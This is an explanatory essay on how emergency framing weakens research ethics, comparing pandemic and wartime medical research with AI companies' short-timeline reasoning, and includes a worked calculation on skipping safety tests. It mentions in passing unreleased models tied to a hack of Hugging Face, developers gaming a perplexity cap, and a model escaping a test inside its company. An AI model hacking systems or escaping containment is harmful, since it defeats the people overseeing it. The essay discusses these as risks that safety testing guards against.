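# How emergency framing weakens research ethics and safety norms, from pandemics to AI labs with short timelines

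## What an emergency changes in research, and what short AI timelines are

Emergency framing means presenting a situation as so urgent that ordinary rules should give way. Doctors, generals and governments have used it in epidemics and wars to justify research they would otherwise have refused. Some of that research saved lives, but some injured people who had never agreed to take part, or produced results too weak to use. Bioethicists use the term "research exceptionalism" for the view that a crisis justifies lower scientific or ethical standards in research. Alex London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued against this view early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

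Many people who build or study artificial intelligence now describe their field in similar terms. They have short timelines, meaning they believe that AI able to transform or endanger society will arrive within a few years. A six-month safety review takes up a third of the remaining time for someone who expects such a system in eighteen months, but only a small fraction for someone who expects it in 2045. Epidemics and wars have loosened the rules in medicine, but whether short timelines have done the same inside AI companies is a separate question.

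### The norms and their counterparts

The rules for research on people mostly grew out of particular abuses and failures. American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first principle is voluntary consent, which means that a person must understand what the researchers intend and be free to refuse. Independent review means approval or scrutiny by people who do not gain from the research going ahead. At a hospital or university, an ethics committee reads the plan before the first volunteer joins, which helps catch risks that an investigator has underestimated or hidden.

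Controlled evidence comes from comparing people who receive a treatment with similar people who do not, ideally with the groups assigned at random. Without the comparison, doctors credit a drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Researchers publish the results, including failures, so that others can check them. Before a trial begins, they also write down which findings would end it. In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in and can then recommend stopping. Researchers need to set the stopping rule in advance because a team that has spent years on a project will usually find a reason to continue.

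AI companies experiment mainly on models, and the people at risk are users and bystanders who never enrolled in a study, so the parallels with pandemic research are loose.

| Norm in research on people | Harm it guards against | Nearest counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Researchers expose people to risks they never accepted | Consent of those affected: users accept terms of service, bystanders accept nothing |
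| Independent review | Investigators judge their own risks | Evaluation of a model by an outside group |
| Controlled evidence | A useless or harmful treatment passes for a good one | Tests for dangerous capabilities and behavior before release |
| Publication | Failures stay hidden and others repeat them | Published safety reports |
| Rules for stopping | A trial runs on after signs of harm | Capability thresholds that trigger a pause |

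Consent has the weakest counterpart in AI development, while the problem with testing is timing. A drug endangers nobody until someone takes it, so a test before use covers most of the risk. An AI company often uses a new model internally before any public release, so a test tied to release can come too late. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026) that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributed some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

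The legal footing differs too. An ethics committee can forbid a trial, but in March 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that companies were voluntarily testing models before deployment.

As for stopping, companies set thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protections each one requires. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a clinical trial's stopping rule: common limits that developers commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the idea is good but that developers could game it. They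 note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

### Declared and asserted emergencies

A declared emergency is one that a public authority announces under a law that specifies which rules may change and for how long. In the United States, only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The declaration unlocks only specific powers that Congress has already written into other statutes, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. In 2022 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged Congress to tighten that limit by letting new declarations expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved them, and by requiring a new vote for every yearly renewal.

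Medicine has its own emergency laws. The US health secretary can declare a public health emergency for 90 days and renew it. A separate declaration under food and drug law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grant an emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unapproved medical product. Ordinary approval of a new drug requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, while an emergency authorization requires reason to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The authorization ends when the separate declaration does, unless the FDA revokes it sooner. Clinical trials of the same product still need consent and ethical review.

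An emergency declaration comes with an official who answers for it, a list of what changes, and a way to end it. It also gives courts something to review. Legal scholars writing in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, have proposed a test for emergency measures that applies only in democracies where courts actively review such measures and clear sunset provisions (clauses that end a power on a set date) limit them. These safeguards don't guarantee that the emergency is real. In *State of Permanent Fake Emergency*, the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig accuses President Trump of invoking false emergencies to justify taking over policing in Washington, sending the National Guard to Los Angeles and imposing tariffs.

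No public authority has declared an emergency over AI. The nearest thing to a declaration came on December 2, 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. As Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, a senator has no power to declare one, and the speech changed no law. Sanders was also asking for tighter rules, through a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that fear of AI catastrophe threatens to make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any actual emergency occurs.

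AI therefore has asserted emergencies, and the people who assert them do not have to list which rules should give way or say when those rules will return. They also often stand to gain from the exemption. A health secretary who relaxes the evidence needed for a vaccine does not normally sell vaccines, whereas an AI executive who says there is no time for ordinary oversight runs a company that would otherwise bear its cost.

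OpenAI's public position shows how a company's arguments can also serve its interests. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI favored minimal additional regulation for almost all uses of AI at the capability of the time. It also said that if superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, people should "not expect typical regulation to be able to do much either." It proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments. A company that sells AI benefits if lawmakers accept both positions on regulation. But the text was not simply a request for an emergency exemption, because it justified light regulation by claiming that present systems are fairly ordinary, not by appealing to urgency, and it raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down.

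Urgency can also push a company the other way. In November 2026, Pachocki published internal measurements of OpenAI's progress even though, by his own account, they give competitors a clearer picture of the company. His stated reason, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), was the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures. Clark had reasoned similarly in 2025, writing that if powerful AI was coming very soon, one might want to require third-party testing and impose far heavier security on the leading companies, even if this slowed progress. Short timelines do not by themselves imply weaker rules. They increase the harm from both delay and mistakes, and people disagree about which has increased more.

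### What people expected in late 2026

When Clark wrote about the "short timeline" community, he meant people who expected powerful AI systems towards the end of 2026 or in 2027. That community has since gained more evidence for its view. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but progress was faster than that. By late November 2026, Mills reported, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

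Pachocki's measurements concern pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability *p* to what comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over what actually came next, so it is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the actual text. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, but he attached no probability to this.

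The evaluation group METR fitted lines to the same data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

There are reasons to be cautious about that line. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI admits the test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is illusory. A model's capability also depends on more than pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127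 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the professional forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further than Pachocki. They predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.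 The forecast therefore shares the uncertainty of both estimates.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He considered the risk from current models low, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported the estimate as applying to a future without proper safeguards. This is one expert's judgment of the danger over ten years rather than a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive, so a person could share it and still expect them in the 2030s. Hubinger has also said that development is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, a worry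 that other staff at the leading companies share.

The main opposing view in late 2026 was compatible with rapid improvement in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect rapid gains to continue. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than the models' capability will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a widening gap between AI's fast progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its progress on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

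If they are right, institutions have more time than the forecasters suppose, and the case for waiving a review because time is short gets weaker. They do not defend every existing rule. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing can become faster and more efficient, and they criticize people who treat present institutions as fixed. Their argument applies less well to some dangers. Hospitals, courts and employers can slow the spread of a technology through society, but they can do little about a model that escapes from a test inside the company that built it. The forecasters and their critics could disagree about 2027 and still want the same safeguards against that narrower risk.

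### Grades of evidence

It is easier to show that people felt hurried than to show that hurry caused them to drop a rule. Three kinds of evidence, which differ in strength, can indicate that hurry was the cause: a stated reason, a document from the time, and an inference by outsiders.

Urgency is a stated reason when people say they cut a corner because time was short. In a small example, Lifland and colleagues opened their forecast by saying that they wanted to publish quickly "given the urgency of the topic," warned of possible errors in the modeling, and invited corrections. They thus told readers that urgency had lowered their standard of checking. A stated reason deserves more suspicion when the stakes are higher, because concern for humanity looks better in public than a desire for revenue.

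Documents from the time include trial protocols, meeting minutes, emails, and the text of a safety policy before and after a change. They are harder to explain away than later recollections because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. They can still mislead if someone has released only the pages favorable to their side.

The weakest grade of evidence is an inference by outsiders. If a company halves its testing time in the month a rival launches a new model, a critic may infer that fear of losing the race caused the cut. But commercial pressure, better testing tools, a mistake, or a decision that the old test no longer measured anything useful would look the same from outside. Insiders' accounts need similar care. The employees who told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety were describing a commercial motive and a fear about future choices. Their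 testimony is serious, but it does not show that anyone has already relaxed a rule because of short timelines.

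## The argument that urgency justifies lower standards

A person can appeal to urgency for selfish reasons and still be right, so the argument needs an answer on its merits. It usually runs like this:

1. In an emergency, delay costs lives.
2. A particular check, such as an ethics review or a safety test, causes delay.
3. The expected benefit of that check is smaller than the cost of the delay.
4. Therefore the people in charge should skip the check.

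People in a hurry often don't compare benefits with harms. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a letter to a bioethics journal early in the COVID-19 pandemic held that "Ethics is only useful if you have the time." Every check takes time, so that reasoning would justify dropping all of them. With the comparison included, the argument is more modest. It depends on a factual claim about one check in one emergency, which can be true of an animal test but false of a placebo group.

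Even when the urgency is real, it justifies lower standards only if the sole choice is between keeping a check unchanged and dropping it. Often the check can be done differently. During the pandemic, some ethics committees met online, and researchers found other ways to obtain consent when they could not meet patients in person. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, a 2026 review of pandemic guidelines, says the standards were supposed to stay the same while the ways of meeting them became more flexible.

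### Status quo risk and human challenge trials

The moral philosophers Chappell and Singer (2020), in *Pandemic ethics*, made probably the best case for relaxing a rule during the pandemic. They defended "risk parity." If society may expose some people, such as health workers, to a certain level of risk to reduce the overall harm from a virus, then it may let fully informed volunteers take a comparable risk in promising research. Many people who faced the virus at work in 2020 had little choice, and Chappell and Singer saw no rational basis for accepting that while turning away a volunteer who had thought the matter over. They still strictly required informed consent, confirmed by an ethics committee, but believed that protections beyond consent brought quickly diminishing moral returns.

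Chappell (2021), in *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk*, explained why ordinary caution can mislead in a pandemic. In normal times most people are fairly safe without a new drug, so a regulator can reasonably assume that an untested product is riskier than doing without it. In a pandemic, doing without it becomes the greater risk. A vaccine's side effects also affect only the person who takes it, while the virus spreads to others. Chappell concluded that the burden of proof should shift, so that an agency that wants to keep a prohibition during a pandemic has to show, with a cost-benefit analysis, that the prohibition lowers the total risk.

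Chappell's examples include the US pause of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021, after early signs that about one recipient in a million developed dangerous blood clots. He called the pause reckless, though the authorities had called it cautious, because COVID-19 was killing so many people. He acknowledged that Americans could get other vaccines and that readers might judge this case differently.

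Chappell's clearest example was human challenge trials. In an ordinary late-stage (phase 3) vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and then wait, often for months, until enough of them have caught the disease to show a difference. In a challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose. Moderna designed its vaccine in mid-January 2020 but did not report that it worked until mid-November, and the FDA authorized it a month later. Chappell argued that challenge trials might have shortened this wait in a pandemic that killed thousands of Americans a day at its peak. The advocacy group 1Day Sooner signed up more than 30,000 people willing to take part. Chappell thought that refusing them meant overriding their choices for their own good, even though those choices would also have benefited everyone else.

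By the end of March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith had designed a way to test coronavirus vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, described in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020). The usual early studies of a vaccine's safety and dose would come first. Researchers would then give small groups of volunteers increasing amounts of the virus to find a dose that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. Next they would randomly assign roughly 100 new volunteers to vaccine or placebo, wait for immunity to develop, expose all of them to the virus, and compare the two groups. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 people in the groups that most needed it, including the elderly, would receive it in an ordinary placebo-controlled safety study. The design replaced only the slow test of whether the vaccine prevents disease,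 and Eyal and colleagues thought it could save several months.

Eyal and colleagues also tried to keep the added risk low. Their trial would enroll only healthy people aged 20 to 45 who were likely to catch the virus anyway, for example because they lived where it was spreading fast. Volunteers would get close monitoring and the best available care, even if hospitals elsewhere were full. The vaccine would protect some of them, and doctors might have better treatments by the time the trial began. Researchers would infect small groups one after another, so that they could stop early if a vaccine made the disease worse. For these reasons, Eyal and colleagues expected the net risk of taking part to be low or even negative.

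Britain's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned a study of this kind in 2020, according to Christopher Chiu, who led it, in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The team gave 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 a low dose of an early strain through the nose and quarantined them for at least two weeks. None had been vaccinated or previously had COVID-19. Ben Killingley and colleagues published the main results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Eighteen volunteers became infected and none became seriously ill, according to O'Hare (2022) in *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection*. Thirteen lost their sense of smell, and three of them had not fully recovered it after 90 days.

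Those results support the claim that researchers can keep the risk low, but 18 infections are too few to prove it. Taken alone, zero serious cases out of 18 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%, although doctors' knowledge of natural infection in young adults suggested a far lower rate.

*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same volunteers, was less reassuring. It compared the 18 infected volunteers with 16 who had received the virus without developing a sustained infection, excluding two others who turned out to have antibodies already. The infected group did slightly worse on tests of memory and thinking, and the gap was still there after a year, though by then it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). None of the volunteers reported lasting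 problems. Still, nobody could have told them about this risk beforehand, because nobody had measured it.

The British study did not speed up any vaccine. It tested none, because its purpose was to establish a safe dose and observe the infection. Its first volunteers entered on March 6, 2021, more than two months after the FDA had authorized Moderna's vaccine. A supporter can fairly answer that officials and researchers did not start work on it soon enough. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites one study's estimate that early challenge trials would have brought forward the licensing of vaccines by between one and eight months, saving between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The higher figure is eight times the lower one, so the whole range comes from uncertainty about how much time the trials would have saved, which is also what the British experience leaves most in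 doubt.

### London and Kimmelman's reply

*Against pandemic research exceptionalism* (London and Kimmelman, 2020), published in *Science* a few weeks after Eyal and colleagues made their proposal, replied to the general argument that urgency justifies lower standards. London and Kimmelman focused mainly on the hundreds of treatment trials that researchers had started in a rush. They wrote that the purpose of research is to reduce uncertainty so that doctors and officials can make better decisions, and that this purpose doesn't change in a crisis. A hurried study that doesn't show whether a drug works saves no time, because someone has to do the work again.

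London and Kimmelman's main example was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Solbakk and colleagues quote them as saying that researchers had registered more than 18 trials of it against COVID-19 in North America alone, with plans to enroll over 75,000 patients. The trials competed for patients and left fewer for trials of other drugs. Running so many trials also made a false positive more likely. If 18 separate trials of a useless drug each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will make the drug look effective is about 60%. According to Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, London and Kimmelman wanted sponsors to test several treatments side by side under a shared protocol, and doctors to join large trials instead of running small ones without a control group.

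There is some evidence that standards did fall. *Following the science?*, a study of 168 papers from the first wave in four leading medical journals, found that COVID-19 papers had smaller samples and shorter follow-up than other papers, and showed signs of weaker methods and reporting. Part of the difference is to be expected, since the first papers on any new disease tend to describe a few cases, but that is a weaker excuse for the poorer reporting.

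London and Kimmelman set five conditions that research should meet even in an emergency. The table compares them with the challenge trial that Eyal and colleagues proposed.

| Condition | What it requires | The proposed challenge trial |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The study fills a major gap in the evidence and tests the most promising options | Met, if researchers chose the vaccines well |
| Rigorous design | The study makes a valid comparison | Mostly met: random assignment and a placebo group, but only young, healthy volunteers |
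| Analytical integrity | Researchers register their analysis in advance and keep to it | Possible to meet; depends on the team |
| Complete reporting | Researchers publish all results promptly | Possible to meet; depends on the team |
| Feasibility | The study can recruit enough people and finish while the answer still matters | Recruitment was easy; the timing was doubtful |

A well-run challenge trial could satisfy most of these conditions. They concern whether a study will produce useful knowledge, and none of them limits the risk a person can agree to take. London and Kimmelman therefore have a good answer to people who want to drop the control group, but only a partial answer to Chappell and Singer, who want to keep scientific standards and raise the limit on risk. The term "research exceptionalism" covers both proposals, which makes London and Kimmelman seem further from Chappell and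 Singer than they are. Chappell and Singer cite an earlier paper by London to support comparing the risks of research with those of other activities. Eyal and colleagues discuss whether risk should be capped, and cite a 2017 report on Zika challenge trials that Kimmelman helped to write.

The reply is strongest on feasibility. Among the arguments against challenge trials, Solbakk and colleagues list an estimate that developing a reliable way to infect volunteers for vaccine tests could take one to two years, by which time ordinary trials would probably have shown whether the vaccines worked. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that the social value of such a trial requires some expectation, not just the possibility, that vaccines will arrive sooner. Chappell concedes the point in principle. He writes that if the trials would not have ended the pandemic sooner, "then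 that's another matter," and leaves it to others to settle whether they would have.

Solbakk and colleagues reply more directly to challenge trials. They appeal to a principle in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, that a participant's interests take priority over those of science and society. They read it as allowing no exception for a crisis, and conclude that it ruled out infecting people with the fully virulent virus while doctors had no rescue treatment. Chappell and Singer answer that a volunteer's interests include a wish to help others. That seems right for a competent adult who has sought out the risk, and it is hard to see how refusing them protects their interests in any sense they would recognize.

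Solbakk and colleagues make a stronger argument about what a volunteer in 2020 could have known. They distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from strict uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where they know only some of the outcomes. A volunteer in 2020 was ignorant of the long-term effects. Chappell responds that people can consent to unknown dangers as long as nobody plays down how much is unknown. On balance, the ethical case for challenge trials seems to survive these objections, but the claim that they would have saved months remains unproven.

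### A worked example

The case for challenge trials does not apply directly to AI companies. Volunteers in those trials agree to the risk and stay isolated until they can no longer infect anyone, whereas bystanders to AI have not agreed to its risks. The virus was also already spreading regardless of what researchers did, while much of the danger from AI comes from the models that companies are deciding whether to release. A company can still point to risks in the status quo, such as diseases that AI might help to cure or a less careful rival, but it would then have to show that its own haste reduces those risks.

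It can still use the general argument, and a small calculation shows how that works. Suppose a company has a new model ready for release, with a 5% chance of a serious flaw. A month of testing would find 60% of such flaws, and the company would fix whatever it found. A flaw that got through would do 100 units of harm. The units can be lives or dollars, provided that the cost of delay uses the same ones. On average, testing then prevents

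0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3 units of harm.

If testing is worth 3 units and a month's delay does 2 units of harm, the company should test. Now suppose its leaders come to believe in short timelines, decide that a month matters more, and raise the harm of delay to 4. Skipping the test then looks better. But the same belief may also mean that the model is more powerful, or that society has less time to recover from a mistake. If that doubles the harm testing could prevent, testing is worth 6 units, and the company should still test.

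| What the company believes | Harm from a flaw | Value of testing | Cost of a month's delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is far off | 100 | 3 | 2 | Test |
| It is close, which raises only the cost of delay | 100 | 3 | 4 | Skip |
| It is close, which also doubles the harm | 200 | 6 | 4 | Test |

More generally, if short timelines multiply the loss from delay by *k* and the harm by *m*, testing is the better choice whenever 3*m* is greater than 2*k*. If the loss from delay doubles, the harm needs to rise by only a little over a third for testing to be the better choice again. Anyone who argues for skipping the test because time is short has to explain why short timelines would increase the loss from delay so much more than the harm.

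Shortening a test can also make it worth running. At 4 units a month, a test worth 3 units produces a net gain if it takes less than three quarters of a month, or about three weeks. A company in the middle row would do better to find a way to run the same test in two weeks than to skip it.

The picture changes again over a series of releases. If the company skips the test ten times, the chance that at least one serious flaw gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing cuts the chance for each release to 0.05 × 0.40, which is 2%, and the chance over ten releases to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. (This assumes that a flaw in one model does not make a flaw in the next more likely, which is generous, since companies build new models with many of the same methods.)

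So the company that never tests still has about a 60% chance of getting through all ten releases without a serious flaw, and its staff might then sincerely believe that the test would have been a waste of time. Chappell warns regulators that a cautious rule can give the best result in 99% of cases and still be disastrous overall if the remaining 1% matters enough, and the same is true of a habit of skipping tests.

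Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. Suppose the harm is 100 units, the chance of a flaw is 5%, and the test catches 60% of flaws. If delay costs 4 units, testing isn't worthwhile, but it becomes so if the chance of a flaw is above 6.7% or the test catches more than 80% of flaws. If delay costs 2 units, testing is worthwhile unless the chance of a flaw is below 3.3%. It seems doubtful that anyone could tell a 3.3% chance from a 6.7% chance for a model unlike any before it.

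Two of the four numbers are easier to check than the others. An outside evaluator can estimate how many flaws a test catches by planting known ones and counting how many the testers find. Past releases give a rough idea of how often models have serious flaws, though they are a weaker guide when capabilities are improving quickly. The harm from a missed flaw and the harm from delay are mostly matters of judgment, and the company usually makes both judgments. It feels the harm from delay directly, through lost sales and impatient staff, while most of the harm from a missed flaw would fall on other people. Even a company that estimated all four numbers honestly could lean towards skipping the test, because it knows much more about the harm from delay.

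When the developers are ignorant in Solbakk and colleagues' sense, they have no defensible number to put into the calculation. It is then useful mainly for showing what somebody has assumed.

### Reasoning inside an emergency

Three writers who take AI risk seriously have given advice on how to think when a situation seems urgent. Their advice bears on who should trust a calculation that urgency justifies lower standards, and when, although none of them is a bioethicist and only one was writing about formal rules.

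Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) for people who were putting their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. She argued that the right response depends on how much time people have and how well they know what to do. Skipping sleep makes sense for someone with a problem to solve in the next five hours, but not for someone who has a year, because losing sleep now leaves them less able to work later. A family that will lose its home unless it pays the mortgage has good reason to give up other things to make the payment. But people who understand their problem poorly should mostly keep their general abilities intact, since they cannot tell which ones they will need.

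She thought the period of highest risk from AI might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had an accurate understanding of how to make AI safe. She put more weight on this lack of understanding than on the dates. She wanted people to protect resources that included integrity and accurate trust in one another's words. She was writing about personal habits, but her reasoning also applies to safety rules. A company can skip one review and lose little, but after two years without reviews, it may no longer have people who know how to do them or outsiders who believe its reports.

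The best objection to Salamon is that ignorance can also be a reason to hurry. Chappell and Singer wanted riskier research because scientists knew so little about COVID-19, and each month of ignorance led to more deaths. People who know little and behave normally may stay ignorant. This objection has force against slowing down all AI safety research, but it doesn't support skipping a safety test, because testing a model is one of the ways people learn more.

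Jack Clark of Anthropic asked what people would regret if their timelines turned out to be wrong. He called some policies "no regret" because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, such as building up independent evaluation of models and helping governments track AI's effects on the economy. Others make sense only if it arrives very soon, and these were mostly the stricter rules already described. If the forecast failed, those rules would have brought little benefit, and the resentment they caused might make companies drop them. Clark did not apply the distinction to loosening rules, but it fits there too. A company that abandons a test because it expects transformative AI within a year may regret that decision if the forecast is wrong.

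But people can also regret what they failed to do. Clark himself thought the "no regret" actions would almost certainly be too little if the short timelines were right. To choose between the two kinds of regret, a company has to estimate how likely short timelines are, so it has to return to the calculation. Suppose it gives them a probability *q*, and short timelines would double the loss from delay without changing the harm that testing could prevent. The expected loss from a month's delay is then 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*. Testing is worth 3 units, so the loss from delay is greater only if *q* is above one half. If short timelines would also double the harm, testing is worth 3 + 3*q*, which is greater than 2 + 2*q* however likely the company thinks short timelines are.

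People also disagree about which actions belong on the list. Clark counted investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation as actions nobody would regret. Salamon wanted chip manufacturing to be less advanced when powerful AI arrived, because that would leave more time. An executive at an AI company may find it easier than she does to believe that nobody would regret making more chips.

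Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gave a more general reason for distrust in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that evolution shaped people to seek power while sincerely believing they would use it for the good of the group. A young revolutionary may honestly think the old leaders are corrupt and that he would do better, and then behave just as they did. His feeling of being justified is poor evidence that he is, because people about to do harm feel the same way. Yudkowsky concluded that people who care about consequences should follow certain rules, such as not cheating to gain power, even when breaking them seems likely to benefit everyone. The title limits the argument to humans, which allows that a mind without these biases could safely weigh ends against means.

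In the worked example, even a modest bias can lead the company's leaders to skip a worthwhile test in good conscience. If the true chance of a flaw is 5% and the company estimates 3%, a test worth 3 units appears to be worth 1.8, which is less than the 2 units lost to a month's delay even on long timelines. If the leaders know they tend to underestimate the risk, they have a reason to commit to a rule before the pressure arrives.

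But people can also have bad reasons for keeping rules. An official who approves a vaccine that kills someone can expect to see the victim's picture in the newspapers, while the people who die waiting for approval are mostly anonymous. To correct for this, Chappell asks readers to imagine one of them, a woman called Sophie who dies of COVID-19 after the government refuses her a vaccine she wanted. If people should distrust their own reasoning, so should the regulator who told Sophie to wait. Someone who always follows Yudkowsky's advice will also keep rules that kill people.

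The argument for letting other people decide whether to break a rule is strongest when the person who wants to break it would gain from doing so. In April 2020 Andrew Catchpole, the chief scientist of hVIVO, said that "in unprecedented times unprecedented measures are required," according to Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* hVIVO's business is running challenge studies, which deliberately infect volunteers, and it became a partner in the British COVID-19 study. Catchpole's interest did not make him wrong, but it was a good reason to let other people decide. A specialist ethics committee set up for the purpose approved the study before anyone received the virus, and the study had an independent data monitoring committee.

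## Exposing people who have not agreed

The volunteers in Britain's coronavirus challenge trial knew researchers would infect them and agreed to it. In other emergencies, researchers and officials have exposed people without asking them, sometimes because asking would have revealed a secret or because people might have refused.

### Wartime research and the plutonium injections

During the Second World War, some American researchers took consent seriously. In October 1942 A. N. Richards, chair of the federal Committee on Medical Research, wrote that risky experiments should use only volunteers who had been told the risks and had signed a statement. Researchers at a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, then got signed consent from about 240 inmates before trying to infect them with gonorrhea, in the hope of finding a way to protect troops. It is doubtful how freely a prisoner can consent.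 In the same years the armed forces used about 60,000 servicemen to test protective clothing and ointments against mustard gas and a similar agent. A 1993 inquiry by the Institute of Medicine reported that many did not know what they were volunteering for and that officers ordered them never to talk about it. Both groups of researchers worked under the pressure of the same war, so that pressure alone does not explain why one did without informed consent.

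Many workers on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, handled plutonium, a new and dangerous metal. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project's doctors wanted to estimate how much plutonium remained in a worker's body from the amount in his excreta, so they needed to know how quickly people excrete it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, reported in 1995 that researchers had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, and others with polonium and uranium. The patients were in hospitals at Oak Ridge or affiliated with the Universities of Rochester, California and Chicago, and none stood to benefit. *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), a report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, states that the doctors believed these patients had "limited life spans." They were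 wrong about some, including Albert Stevens, whose doctors thought he had stomach cancer. He had an ulcer and lived until 1966.

Most of the patients probably did not know what they were getting. During the war even the word "plutonium" was secret, so a doctor could not have given a full explanation. In its chapter *The AEC's Reaction*, the Advisory Committee found no documents showing consent on which the government could have relied. One of the Chicago doctors claimed in 1974 that patients there had given some form of oral consent.

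Only three of the 18 plutonium injections took place before Japan surrendered in August 1945. The researchers carried on in much the same way after the war, when workers still needed protection but the wartime deadline had gone.

Secrecy helped them do so, and after the war it had little to do with foreign enemies. In December 1946 a senior Manhattan Project doctor recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the program the next month, and in February 1947 one of its officers refused to declassify the report. He warned that releasing it without documents covering the legal side would expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity.

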